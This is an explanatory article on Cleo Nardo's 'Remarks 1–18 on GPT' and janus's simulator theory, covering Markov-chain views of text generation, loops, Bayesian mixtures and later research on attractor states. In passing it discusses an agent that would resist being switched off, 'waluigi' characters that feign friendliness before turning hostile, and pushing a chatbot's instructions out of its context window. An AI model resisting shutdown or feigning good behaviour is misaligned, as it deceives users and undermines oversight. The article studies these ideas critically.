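# Cleo Nardo's "Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)" and the simulator view of language models

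## The post and the idea it builds on

*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* is an essay on how to think about large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Cleo Nardo published it on 20 March 2023 on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long debated the risks of AI. GPT, short for "generative pre-trained transformer", is OpenAI's name for its own models, but Nardo mostly uses it for any model of this type. Much of the essay builds on "Simulators", which a writer using the name janus had posted on LessWrong half a year earlier. janus compared a language model to a law of physics that applies to text, and the characters in the text to the things a physical law governs.

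### How a language model writes

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or part of one. For any stretch of text, it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each prediction is a list of 50,257 probabilities that add up to one.

The model learns to make these predictions from a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. Every sentence supplies several exercises. In janus's example, "The answer is a question", the model has to predict "answer" after "The", then "is" after "The answer", and so on. For each exercise, the training program computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 50 per cent gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 1 per cent gives 4.6. The program then adjusts the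 model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty.

This penalty is lowest, on average, when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Suppose some phrase continues with "tea" 70 per cent of the time and with "coffee" the other 30. A model that assigns those probabilities has an average penalty of 0.61, while a model that puts 99 per cent on "tea" has an average penalty more than twice as high. A model with no training beyond this is called a base model.

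A program generates text from the model's predictions by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The program raises each probability to the power of one divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If three tokens have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 changes them to about 78, 20 and 2, and a temperature of 2 to about 47, 33 and 19. At temperature zero the program always takes the most likely token.

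The model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Text that has dropped out of the window has no effect on the next token. GPT-4 came out six days before Nardo's post with a window of 8,192 tokens, and OpenAI gave some customers a version with 32,768, about fifty pages. Windows have grown a great deal since, but Nardo's mathematics starts from the fact that they are limited.

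A base model is awkward to use. When asked for the capital of France, it may continue with "Paris" or with more quiz questions, because both kinds of continuation appear in documents on the internet. Developers therefore put it through post-training, which uses examples or rewards to turn it into an assistant or agent. Nardo's other well-known post of that month, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, briefly describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method OpenAI used. People score the model's replies, a second model learns to predict those scores, and developers then train the language model to produce replies with high predicted scores.

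"Simulators" is about what predictive training alone produces. janus wrote it from long experience with GPT-3, almost three months before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Like ChatGPT, the language models almost everyone uses today are post-trained. janus's list of open questions includes how far post-training moves a model away from what predictive training produces.

### "Simulators"

In the 2010s, people who worried about advanced AI had to guess what form it would take. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) had a chapter on oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools, and most of the theory concerned agents, systems that act to bring about a goal. janus complained that GPT-3 was none of these, although it could pass for nearly any of them.

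AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is janus's example of an agent because it chooses moves in order to win. GPT-3 can write characters who pursue goals, such as a smuggler who plans a route, works out whom to bribe and worries about visas. But the smuggler disappears when the scene changes, and the same network would write the border guard just as readily. janus found no single goal that accounts for both characters, and training had not rewarded the model for getting either of them what they wanted.

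janus argued against the view that GPT is an agent whose only goal is to play roles well or to predict text well. janus took this view seriously because Gwern Branwen, another early and heavy user of GPT-3, had said that long use of the model made people think of it that way. According to janus, an agent that wanted to predict text should try to make text easier to predict, try to improve itself, and resist being switched off. Nothing in the training encourages any of that, because the model only predicts text that people have already written. It never generates its own text during training, so it is never rewarded for the effects of that text. This argument is good for base models but weaker for models after reinforcement learning, which scores text the model has generated.

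An oracle is a system built to give true answers, while a base model learns to give likely continuations. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* gives some examples where the likely answer is false. The likely answer to the question of what colour angers a bull, for instance, is red, which is a common misconception. Better training on the same text would not fix this, since the text contains the misconception.

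The same fact explains why asking a model to play someone clever can improve its answers. People who write a clever character usually give the character better answers than they would give a random poster on a forum, so a prompt that describes someone clever makes good answers more likely as continuations, without changing the network. janus quotes a user who told GPT-3 to simulate a very clever version of itself and then got the correct answer straight away, though this is only one anecdote. Nardo recommends a more elaborate version, in which the prompt describes a character called Alice as smart, honest and equipped with an encyclopaedia before asking her anything.

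Genies, in this scheme, carry out commands. OpenAI had already made models that did this, but janus regarded following instructions as one of many patterns in human writing, which further training can make more prominent. janus treated tools in much the same way. Of the terms janus considered, "behaviour cloning" came closest. Engineers use it for a program that learns a skill by copying a demonstrator. But the term suggests that the program copies a single person, and most prompts people give GPT describe situations that occur nowhere in its training text.

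janus's own word was *simulator*: the trained model, regarded as a general rule for continuing text. A *simulacrum* (plural *simulacra*) is a character or other thing that appears in the text the rule produces. The smuggler is a simulacrum, and so is the clever Alice. So, on this view, is the polite assistant that introduces itself as ChatGPT.

The comparison with physics is meant to distinguish the simulator from what it simulates. A student who fails an exam doesn't show that the laws of physics are bad at algebra, even though those laws governed every movement of the student's pen, and another student can pass under the same laws. janus thought that researchers were making this mistake with GPT-3 when they tested it in one format and reported the score as the model's ability. Small changes to the prompt repeatedly overturned such results. In one case janus cites, posing a list-sorting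 task as Python code raised accuracy by 400 per cent.

Janus drew what the essay calls the prediction orthogonality thesis from the same distinction. A model whose only objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill, up to the limit of the model's own power. Even a very good predictor will write a fool if the text calls for one.

janus uses the term *simulation objective* for the training goal described above, which is to match the probabilities with which each possible next token follows each stretch of text in the training data. In its strict form, the penalty must be lowest when the model predicts the true probabilities, and it must apply to each prediction separately. janus contrasts this with generative adversarial networks, image-making systems in which one network is trained to fool another. One such system, for drawing anime characters, always hid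 the hands, because hands are hard to draw and it could choose poses that avoided them. A next-token predictor can't avoid hard cases this way in training, because the penalty applies to every next token in the text, whether or not that token is easy to predict.

The physics comparison has limits, and janus states several of them. Much of what a simulacrum knows is in the network, whereas a student's knowledge of algebra is in the student and not in the laws of physics. A page of text also leaves out nearly everything about the situation that produced it, so the model has to infer what a physicist would have as data. Many different "laws" could also fit the same training text but make different predictions about new kinds of text.

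Readers can also take "simulator" to mean more than janus intended, namely that the network predicts an author by running a working model of the author inside itself. janus's shortest statement of the idea, in *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, is more modest: "Predictors are (with a sampling loop) simulators!" On that reading, the text is what runs forward in time. Critics have asked how much of the theory is left when it is read this modestly.

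### The eighteen remarks

By early 2023 a small group had formed around these ideas. They met over several months to look for the theory's central structures and open problems. Their *Simulator seminar sequence* included a post on "semiotic physics", a physics of signs, published on 27 February. Nardo used that phrase as the title of Remark 7.

*Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* carries the label "Highly-compressed insights about LLMs", LLM being short for large language model. That might lead one to expect a page of aphorisms. LessWrong puts the reading time at 37 minutes, and the text has definitions, lemmas, matrices and a set of exercises, one of which asks the reader to write a short script. The remarks fall roughly into these groups:

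| Remarks | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | What "GPT" refers to, and why long runs of generated text deserve study |
| 4–6 | The mathematics of such runs, including repetitive loops and chatbots that turn hostile |
| 7–10 | The simulator idea as a formula, and a serious difficulty with it |
| 11, 15, 16 | Prompting as a kind of engineering and programming |
| 12, 17 | Simulacra as a subject of study, and whether they are real |
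| 13, 14 | Why training should produce a simulator, and an idealised model for reasoning about it |
| 18 | Which fields of knowledge to trust about language models |

The post is less about simulators than its reputation suggests. In the comments, Nardo counts only Remarks 7, 8, 9, 10, 12 and 17 as being about simulators. This strict count leaves out Remark 6, on characters that only pretend to be friendly, and Remark 16, on an imagined prompting language whose basic instructions are simulacra. It is still a useful guide, because most of the other twelve remarks could be right even if janus were wrong about simulators.

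Nardo opens the post by naming Remarks 3 and 15 as the most important and as "entirely self-contained", but ends Remark 2 by calling it the most critical point in the article. The conflict is mild, since Remark 3 relies on the distinction drawn in Remark 2 between the function that predicts one token (Static GPT) and the process of running it repeatedly (Dynamic GPT). But Remark 3 uses both names without explaining them, so it is hardly self-contained. Remark 15, which compares a language model to an early home computer, does stand on its own.

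Readers seem to have liked this post less than its predecessors. According to LessWrong's topic page on simulator theory, it had 145 points and 35 comments, while "Simulators" had 631 points and "The Waluigi Effect" had 628. The top-rated comment was by cfoster0, who found it hard to be charitable and thought the post mixed interesting intuitions with obscure restatements of familiar material, strained analogies and some claims that seemed wrong. Another commenter, veered, thought this was unfair and welcomed the attempt at a common vocabulary, but agreed that several passages only listed textbook facts. Nardo replied to cfoster0 by wondering whether the post should be broken up, and the list of simulator remarks comes from that reply.

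### What Nardo wrote before and after

Nardo's public work consists mainly of posts on LessWrong and its sister site, the Alignment Forum. Nardo had already given a "quasi-formal" version of simulator theory in *The Waluigi Effect* (3 March 2023), which is better known for its claim that training a chatbot to have a good quality makes the opposite quality easier to bring out. Nardo argued that a long enough conversation would end with the chatbot in its bad character. In Remark 6, Nardo partly corrects this, noting that a conversation can get stuck in other ways too. In replies to critics (*All of Cleo Nardo's Comments + Replies*), Nardo went further, calling the original argument "sloppy" and saying that the change of character is not inevitable.

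In the remarks, Nardo announces two further articles, one on whether Dynamic GPT is an agent (Remark 2) and one connecting the matrices in Remark 4 with chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. In Remark 10, Nardo describes what he calls the central difficulty in putting simulator theory on a firm footing. He says that quantum physics has solved a very similar problem, but omits the solution "for the sake of brevity", joking that a quick reader might publish it first. Neither the articles nor the solution seems to have appeared. The missing solution is the most serious gap, because the simulator half of the post depends on it.

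Nardo later wrote about other subjects. The sequence *Game Theory without Argmax* develops a mathematics of agents without utility functions or maximisation, then discusses principles of social justice. In *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, Nardo (2025) considers how people could give an untrustworthy AI reason to believe their promise of a later reward for good behaviour.

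## GPT as a process that moves from page to page

At each step of text generation, the program adds a token to the end of the text and, once the context window is full, drops one from the start. Most accounts leave out the dropped token. Nardo opens *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* with it, on the grounds that people who ignore it will draw wrong conclusions about what GPT does.

### Static GPT and Dynamic GPT

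Dynamic GPT runs Static GPT repeatedly and drops tokens as part of that process. Static GPT only returns the probabilities for the next token.

Nardo thinks Dynamic GPT is more powerful than Static GPT. Static GPT does a fixed amount of computation per token, however hard the question. Dynamic GPT can write down intermediate results and use them later. Nardo calls it "practically Turing-complete", meaning that it can in practice carry out any computation. It is only "practically" so because a true Turing machine has unlimited memory, and Dynamic GPT, like a laptop, does not.

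They also differ in how well researchers can understand them. Someone who had worked out the whole network would understand Static GPT but might not understand Dynamic GPT, because simple rules can produce complicated behaviour over many steps. Nardo compares this to Stockfish, a chess program. Everything Stockfish does depends on the computer's processor, but studying the processor is a poor way to find out why Stockfish sacrificed a rook. In Remark 3, Nardo complains that alignment researchers have spent too much effort on Static GPT, which corresponds to the processor. This is a little unfair, because GPT's network contains most of the knowledge that turns up in its text, whereas a processor contains no knowledge of chess. Still, some behaviour, such as getting stuck in a loop, appears only over many tokens, not in any single prediction.

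### Prediction and simulation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the risks of AI since the early 2000s, objected to calling GPTs simulators. He considers them predictors, and argues that predicting a text can take far more ability than writing it. One of his examples is a web page that lists cryptographic hashes, each followed by the text it came from. A hash function turns any text into a short scrambled string, and a good one makes it practically impossible to recover the text from the string. Writing the page is easy because a computer calculates a hash in an instant, but a model that has to predict the page must work out each text from its hash. So training on human text doesn't cap a model at human ability.

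Yudkowsky's argument is right about the training task, though it doesn't show how far any actual model has got with it. Whether the argument counts against the simulator view depends on which GPT one means. DragonGod, a commenter on the remarks, summed up Remark 2 as "Static GPT: GPT as predictor" and "Dynamic GPT: GPT as simulator". The argument is about the predictor, and by janus's account a predictor run in a loop is a simulator, so the two descriptions don't conflict.

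The hash example shows, however, that the loop can go wrong. If Static GPT gave every token exactly the right probability, Dynamic GPT would produce pages just like those in the training text, with hashes that match their texts. A real model can't invert the hash. The best it can do is give equal probability to each possible character of the hash, and then spread probability over plausible texts. Run in a loop, it prints a random string followed by a text that doesn't match. A human writer would have picked the text first. A model can therefore predict about as well as is feasible and still be bad at simulating pages that put a result before its cause.

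### A Markov chain of pages

Remark 4 describes Dynamic GPT as a Markov chain, a process in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Nardo calls the full contents of the window a page-state, and pads short prompts with null tokens so that every page has the same length. The current page determines the probabilities for the next token, and so for the next page.

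In HLRS's *Transformers as Markov processes*, a philosopher who had not found it obvious that GPT is a Markov process checks the claim step by step, including the line of code in a small GPT that crops text longer than the window. The result takes its simple form only if each state is a whole page. If the states were single tokens, the next token would depend on all the tokens in the window, not just the latest one.

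With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a window of 2,048 tokens, GPT-3 has about 10^9628 possible pages. From any page, the process can move to at most 50,257 others, because all but one of the new page's tokens come from the old page. Nardo imagines a table with a row and a column for every page, where each entry is the chance of moving from one page to another. Only a fraction of about 4.5 × 10^-9624 of the entries is nonzero. Multiplying the table by itself gives the chances for two steps, and its 2,048th power gives the chances of moving from a full page to a completely new one. Nardo notes that this last table has no zeros.

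Remark 4 also wrongly states that a page fits in a 31 kB file. Picking one token out of 50,257 takes 15.6 bits, so a page of 2,048 tokens takes about 32,000 bits, or 4 kilobytes. A commenter called Nnotm spotted the mix-up of bits and bytes, and Remark 15 has the right figure. Remark 15 compares GPT to a home computer, with Static GPT as the processor and the window as the memory. A window of 32,768 tokens holds 64 kilobytes, the same as the memory of a Commodore 64.

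That calculation is correct, but only for the larger version of GPT-4. The standard version's 8,192 tokens come to 16 kilobytes. Remark 15 also doubles the windows of earlier models, listing 2,048 tokens for GPT-2 instead of 1,024, and 4,096 for GPT-3 instead of the 2,048 given in Remark 4. Several developers now offer windows of a million tokens, which by the same calculation is about 2 megabytes, or the memory of about thirty Commodore 64s. All these figures measure only the page and exclude the network, which takes up 350 gigabytes for GPT-3.

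### Is dull text inevitable?

Remark 5 is about "mode collapse", Nardo's term for Dynamic GPT getting trapped in monotonous text. Nardo says that seeing GPT as a finite Markov chain makes it clear why this is inevitable, and describes three forms of it.

An *absorbing state* is a page that almost always leads back to itself. Nardo's example is a page of 2,048 zeros. When GPT adds a zero at the end and drops one from the start, the page stays the same. GPT can't count the zeros that have dropped out of its window, so it is no more likely to write something else after 5,000 zeros than after 2,048.

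A *periodic orbit* is a short cycle of pages. If a page repeats "the dog and" from start to finish, the next page starts with "dog", the one after with "and", and the fourth page is identical to the first.

An *absorbing set* is a group of pages that the process is unlikely to leave, even though it may never repeat a page. Nardo's example is the set of pages filled with random zeros and ones. The next digit is equally likely to be zero or one, so the new page is another random string.

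These are good descriptions of how the process can get stuck, but they don't show that it must. At temperature zero, though, a loop is guaranteed, because each page has only one successor and there are finitely many pages. The process must eventually return to a page it has already visited, and from then on it repeats forever. But the loop could be up to 10^9628 pages long, and the argument doesn't show that it would be dull.

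Above temperature zero, even the loop isn't guaranteed. Tomek Korbak, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in the comments that a language model gives every token a nonzero probability, so it can escape from any page. Nardo answered that temperature zero would give exact absorbing states, which is true, but people usually run these models at higher temperatures. Nardo had also already conceded Korbak's point in Remark 4, since a table without zeros means that GPT can get from any page to any other.

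Nardo defines an absorbing state as one where the chance of staying put at each step is close to one, which allows for a small chance of escape. Nardo then claims in a lemma that the chance of staying remains close to one over any number of steps, so the process is "unlikely to ever leave". The lemma is false, because with a 99.9 per cent chance of staying at each step, the chance of staying for 5,000 steps in a row is about 0.7 per cent.

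GPT might still spend most of a very long run in dull text, depending on how often it enters such text and how often it leaves. If it enters a loop once in 10,000 steps and leaves once in a million, it will spend 99 per cent of its time in loops. If the rates are swapped, it will spend 1 per cent. We can't infer either rate from the number of possible pages.

Mikhail Samin raised a related doubt about the random digits. Patterns will appear by chance, and a model that detects a pattern will continue it, so the text should drift away from randomness. Nardo replied that order disappears more easily than it emerges. This is a fair answer to Samin's most extreme example, a page that becomes all zeros by luck, since the chance of 2,048 zeros in a row is about 3 × 10^-617. But Samin's argument depends only on slight patterns that the model then strengthens, and language models do tend to strengthen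 repetition.

Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) worked out the mathematics rigorously in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, which mentions Nardo's post in a footnote as a high-level discussion of a similar idea. They proved that the process has exactly one long-run distribution over pages, whatever the prompt. They also trained a tiny model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a context window of three. It settled into its long-run distribution after about 300 steps at temperature 1 and about 30 at temperature 2, but had not reached it after a million steps at temperature 0.2.

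A model of realistic size cannot reach the long run in practice. Zekri and colleagues guarantee a speed for reaching it that depends on the smallest chance of moving from one full page to another in a window's worth of steps. GPT-3 has 10^9628 possible pages, so that chance is at most 10^-9628, and the guarantee is uninformative until the model has written roughly 10^9631 tokens, far more than in any run people have observed.

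### The waluigi model

Remark 6 applies the same mathematics to the "waluigi", a character that acts like the well-behaved one until it reveals itself as the opposite. Nardo's toy model has a friendly token, an unfriendly token and a blank. The writer is either a "luigi", which always prints the friendly token, or a waluigi, which prints the friendly token 90 per cent of the time and the unfriendly one 10 per cent. Once the window contains an unfriendly token, the waluigi prints only unfriendly tokens. The language model initially assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the luigi and 10 per cent to the waluigi. At each step, it uses Bayes' rule to update these probabilities from the tokens in the window, then draws the next token.

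Each friendly token is slightly better evidence for the luigi. If the window contains *k* of them and nothing unfriendly, the probability that a waluigi is writing is

0.1 × 0.9^k / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9^k)

and the chance that the next token is unfriendly is a tenth of that. The results for a window full of friendly tokens are:

| Window | Chance of turning at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
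| 10 tokens | 0.37% | about 270 steps |
| 50 tokens | 0.0057% | about 17,500 steps |
| 2,048 tokens | 2 × 10^-96 | about 5 × 10^95 steps |

Nardo concludes that the process ends up on a page of unfriendly tokens in the long run. This is correct for any finite window, because old tokens are deleted. In a ten-token window, each new friendly token pushes out an old one, so the evidence for the luigi never exceeds ten tokens' worth. The waluigi's probability stays at 3.7 per cent, and because the chance of turning unfriendly never shrinks, the process eventually turns. With an unlimited window, the evidence would keep building, and the chance of turning would shrink so fast that 90 per cent of runs would stay friendly for ever.

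With GPT-3's real window, the toy model behaves almost as if the window were unlimited. About 10 per cent of runs turn bad, nearly all of them within the first fifty tokens. The rest would take 5 × 10^95 steps on average to turn bad. At a hundred tokens a second, that is about 5 × 10^93 seconds, whereas the universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Nardo remarks that longer windows make absorbing states "stickier", but in this model they also make the friendly page much stickier.

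This model of GPT also assumes that the waluigi's turn is permanent. Korbak found this implausible because a real language model can always make the character friendly again.

### Does anything get deleted?

Several readers doubted that real systems work the way Remark 1 describes. LeBleu stopped reading partway through the post for this reason. LeBleu wrote that OpenAI's API returns an error when the text is too long instead of deleting any of it, so the programmer decides what to cut. LeBleu's own software had GPT summarise the oldest messages and put the summary at the start, which loses much less than dropping tokens one by one.

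Robert_AIZI suggested that a chatbot probably keeps its opening instructions and cuts from the text after them. Otherwise, users could remove the instructions by typing a lot, and the people who try to break ChatGPT's rules would have noticed. Robert_AIZI also added a fourth token to the waluigi model, which guarantees friendly behaviour while it is in the window. If the program deletes from the front, this token eventually drops out and the waluigi can then appear. If the program keeps the first token and deletes from the second onward, the friendly page is permanently stable.

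Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of language models, asked where anyone uses token deletion. GPT-4's window was so long that people seldom filled it, and Nanda predicted that basically all the interesting behaviour would happen within 32,000 tokens. Others had also doubted Remark 1, and Nardo was "tempted to defer" to Nanda, but still expected people to fill any window, however large, with facts about the user, recent news or long descriptions of useful characters. RogerDearnaley later added that models recall less from a long text, especially from its middle. This could weaken old evidence much as deletion does, though less abruptly.

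Korbak raised a different problem, which is that Nardo's formalism gives no special role to the marker that shows where each training document ends. A model learns to ignore whatever comes before this marker, so a page about cats and a page about dogs should lead to the same continuation if both have the marker and then the same opening words. In ordinary use, generation stops when the model produces an end marker, so stopping is the only state that a chatbot really can't leave on its own.

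### Loops in real models

Later experiments support the existence of Nardo's loops better than Nardo's explanation of them. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to models that write out long chains of reasoning. They counted an answer as looping if the same 30-token sequence appeared at least 20 times. At low temperature, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76 per cent of its answers, and a 32-billion-parameter version looped in 37 per cent. Looping mostly disappeared at higher temperatures.

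All these models have finite windows, so finiteness can't explain the differences between them. Pipis and colleagues blame imperfect learning. One small model looped in 30 per cent of its answers, while its teacher, the larger model whose answers it was trained on, looped in only 4 per cent. Suppose a teacher takes the right next step 70 per cent of the time and goes back to the start 30 per cent. A student that can't distinguish the right step from four others will spread the 70 per cent over all five, at 14 per cent each. Going back is then the most likely move, and at temperature zero the student makes it every time. The repeated text makes further repetition more likely, which is the effect Samin's objection relies on.

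Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, studied a process closer to Nardo's, because it discards old text. They had models paraphrase a sentence over fifteen rounds, giving them only the latest version each time. The results alternated between two similar sets of wordings. They compared each version with the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. Six of the models they tested scored between 0.60 and 0.86 in English, while a text and its direct paraphrase would score about 0.32.

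The cycle persisted at higher temperatures, with different prompts and even when Wang and colleagues switched between four models. Swapping words around in 5 per cent of the text lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.62. Part of the regularity came from the method, since they kept the most probable of ten paraphrases in each round. The cycle weakened when they picked one at random.

The best-known case involves whole conversations. Anthropic's 2025 safety report on Claude Opus 4 found that two copies of the model, talking to each other with hardly any instructions, turned to consciousness and their own existence in 90 to 100 per cent of conversations. By the thirtieth turn, most had moved on to cosmic unity, with Sanskrit, emoji and blank "silence". One transcript contained the same spiral emoji 2,725 times. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said that nobody had trained for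 it. It also appeared within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated safety tests, where the model had quite different tasks.

Thirty turns of chat are unlikely to fill a modern context window, so deletion probably didn't contribute to the bliss. This fits Nanda's prediction better than it fits Remark 1. When Anthropic let the two copies end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, typically before any bliss appeared.

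The end state also varies from model to model. According to *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of later tests with the same design, Claude Opus 4 talked most about consciousness, and Claude Opus 4.6 about whether it was merely performing. The 2026 post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes one pair that kept refining a set of governance rules, and others that spent 30 to 50 per cent of their turns saying goodbye.

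A commenter on *models have some pretty funny attractor states* ran the transcripts through a compression program, which shrinks repetitive text the most. Conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 shrank about 12-fold, and those of a model called Trinity Large shrank 57-fold. One of the post's authors suspects that these conversations drift so far from post-training that the model reverts to behaving like a base model, which includes plain repetition. Results from Olmo-3-32B-Think, an open model whose developers released snapshots from its training, give this some support. The final version's conversations shrank 17-fold, while those of snapshots from an earlier stage of post-training shrank 17- to 54-fold.

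## GPT as a weighted mixture of text sources

In the waluigi model, GPT behaves as if it were unsure which of two writers produced the page. Remark 8 of *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)* extends this to all kinds of text. It is Nardo's attempt to express janus's simulator idea as a formula.

### The formula

The formula starts from a collection of possible sources of text, which Nardo calls premises. A premise is a complete text-generating process, so it gives a probability to every possible sequence of tokens. Each premise *s* has a prior probability P(*s*), which is its weight before the model has read anything. Once there is a page to read, Bayes' rule gives the new weight:

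weight of *s* = P(*s*) × P(page | *s*) / P(page)

Here P(page | *s*) is the probability that the premise would produce this page. P(page) is the sum of P(*s*) × P(page | *s*) over all premises, which makes the weights add up to one. The model's prediction is the weighted average of what the premises predict:

P(next token | page) = sum over *s* of (weight of *s*) × P(next token | page, *s*)

Nardo calls the weights "amplitudes", a term from quantum physics.

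A premise is the whole process that produces a text, and it can contain several characters. In one of Nardo's examples, a premise produces a dialogue in which Julius Caesar and Cicero discuss their mothers, and the two men are simulacra within that premise. A premise produces only text, but a simulacrum can hear or see things and may never speak. A storyline is one particular endless sequence of tokens, such as a single transcript continued forever. Nardo had earlier called premises simulacra, but corrects this in Remark 8.

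The post's worked example is the prompt "Alice tosses a coin 100 times and the results were". Suppose the model has three premises: a fair coin with a weight of 0.9, a coin that always lands heads with 0.05, and one that always lands tails with 0.05. (The post once prints 0.95 for the fair coin, which would bring the total to 1.05.) If every toss comes up heads, the weights change like this:

| Heads so far | Weight of fair coin | Weight of always-heads coin | Chance of another head |
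|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The first head rules out the always-tails coin. Each further head halves the probability that a fair coin would have produced the page, while the probability for the always-heads coin stays at 1.

### Do the weights drift?

According to Remark 9, the expected change in a weight is zero. For example, the always-heads coin starts with a weight of 0.05. Half the time the first toss is a head, which raises the weight to 0.10, and half the time it is a tail, which lowers the weight to zero, so the average is still 0.05.

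The same holds for any premise *s*. When a token *t* appears, the weight of *s* changes by a factor of P(*t* | *s*) / P(*t*). Since *t* appears with probability P(*t*), averaging over all tokens cancels P(*t*) and leaves the old weight times the sum of P(*t* | *s*), which is one. A quantity with this property is called a martingale. The tokens have to come from the model's own probabilities. If someone types in the results of a real fair coin instead, the weight of the always-heads premise tends to fall.

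Deletion breaks the rule, as Nardo acknowledges. Suppose the window holds the prompt and only the last ten tosses, a tail followed by nine heads. The tail rules out the always-heads coin, so its weight is zero. At the next toss, the tail drops out. If the new toss is a head, the window then holds ten heads and the weight jumps to 0.98. This happens half the time, so the expected weight goes from 0 to 0.49 in one step. Nardo calls the weights "approximately martingale", but the approximation is poor in this example.

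Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested real models for a closely related property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* If the premises are coins with fixed biases and their expected weights stay constant, then the probability a model assigns to heads should be the same, on average, before and after it adds tosses of its own. The researchers showed models such as Llama 2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 the results of 50 tosses, had each model continue the sequence many times, and compared the continuations with those of an exact Bayesian reasoner.

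Over 25 further tosses, most models stayed within the expected range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, many more drifted out of it. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that this kind of learning from the prompt is not Bayesian. They also pointed out that small errors accumulate: a model with a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step has a 22 per cent chance of doing so within 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance within 100. The formula could therefore be fairly accurate for the next sentence but inaccurate for a whole chapter.

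Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, were more favourable. They attributed most errors to the models' priors. With no tosses in the prompt, every model they tested favoured heads, and base models generally gave heads a probability of 60 to 80 per cent even when the prompt stated a different bias. Once the prompt included some tosses, the models' predictions moved roughly as Bayes' rule requires, except that older tosses counted for less. They found this by switching the coin from 75 to 25 per cent heads halfway through. Like deletion, giving older tosses less weight can make the mixture weights drift.

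Larger models don't always follow the formula more closely. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that larger and more capable base models update more coherently. But *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven post-trained models on coin tosses and found that the smaller ones updated too little, while the larger ones often moved too far towards certainty.

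Samanta and colleagues also ran a test with the same structure as Remark 8. A model saw up to fifty film ratings from a user who belonged to one of four types, then predicted the user's rating of another film. Larger models identified the type more accurately, but their rating predictions did not reliably improve. If the formula were literally true, better weights would give better predictions. But the models identified the type by answering multiple-choice questions, and those answers may not reflect the weights they used to predict ratings.

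Even the clearest failures in these tests are evidence only against particular mixtures. A model whose predictions drift when it should be predicting a fixed coin could be doing perfect Bayesian inference for coins whose bias changes over time. If any premises are allowed, it is hard to see what result would refute Remark 8.

### The preferred decomposition problem

Nardo discusses this difficulty in Remark 10. Any language model can be written as a mixture of premises in at least two trivial ways. The first uses a single premise, the model itself, with a weight of one. The second uses a separate premise for every possible text. Each premise always outputs its text, and its weight is the probability the model gives that text.

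In the coin example, the first trivial mixture contains one coin that usually behaves fairly and sometimes doesn't. The second contains 2^100 fixed lists of results (the post prints 2^-100). Both make the same predictions as the three coins. The lists that start with a head have a total weight of 0.5, and those that start with two heads have 0.275, so the chance of a second head after the first is 0.275 / 0.5, or 0.55, as before. The model's output can't show which mixture is right. Nardo concludes that until there is another way to choose between them, the theory is "either ill-defined, trivial, or arbitrary".

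Nardo writes in Remark 9 that the martingale property will help to solve this, but never explains how. The property isn't enough on its own. Its derivation assumes nothing about what the premises are, so with an unlimited context window both trivial mixtures have it too.

De Finetti's theorem, which Nardo doesn't mention, gives a principled answer for coins. Falck and colleagues use it to connect their test with Bayes' rule. The theorem covers infinite sequences in which the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. Any such sequence of tosses is a mixture of coins with fixed biases, and that mixture is unique. In Nardo's example, it consists of the fair coin and the two one-sided ones. The theorem doesn't extend to ordinary text, because the order of words matters.

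Nardo considers a pragmatic answer, which is to prefer whichever mixture is most useful to people. On this view, three coins are a good choice because an expert on each coin could predict its tosses, and the three predictions could then be averaged. Nardo agrees that this is useful, but wants the choice to depend on the model's structure rather than on who is studying it. A commenter named veered suggested choosing premises that divide neatly into simulacra and have simulacra in common. That would suit a theory about characters, but it would still require a way to divide a premise into simulacra.

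### The analogy with quantum physics

Nardo hoped to get the objective answer from physics. Remark 7, on "semiotic physics", compares the table of moves between pages with the equation that governs a quantum state. People describe the physical world in terms of objects such as tigers and chairs, although neither appears in the equation. Nardo wanted to copy the steps that lead from the equation to these objects, and use them to get from page probabilities to simulacra. A comparison table in the post labels these steps "Hairy maths" for physics and "Similar hairy maths (???)" for language models.

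Quantum physics has a similar problem. A quantum state can be written as a sum of other states in many different ways. In the many-worlds interpretation, some of these sums describe separate branches of reality, and physicists have to explain why one branch contains a live cat and another a dead one, rather than each containing a blend of the two. The usual answer is decoherence, in which contact with the surroundings very quickly suppresses interference between certain states, so that they behave as separate branches.

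Nardo left out the GPT version of the solution, which faces an obstacle. Decoherence suppresses interference, which occurs because quantum amplitudes can cancel each other out. The weights in Remark 8 are ordinary probabilities, which cannot cancel, so there would be no interference to suppress.

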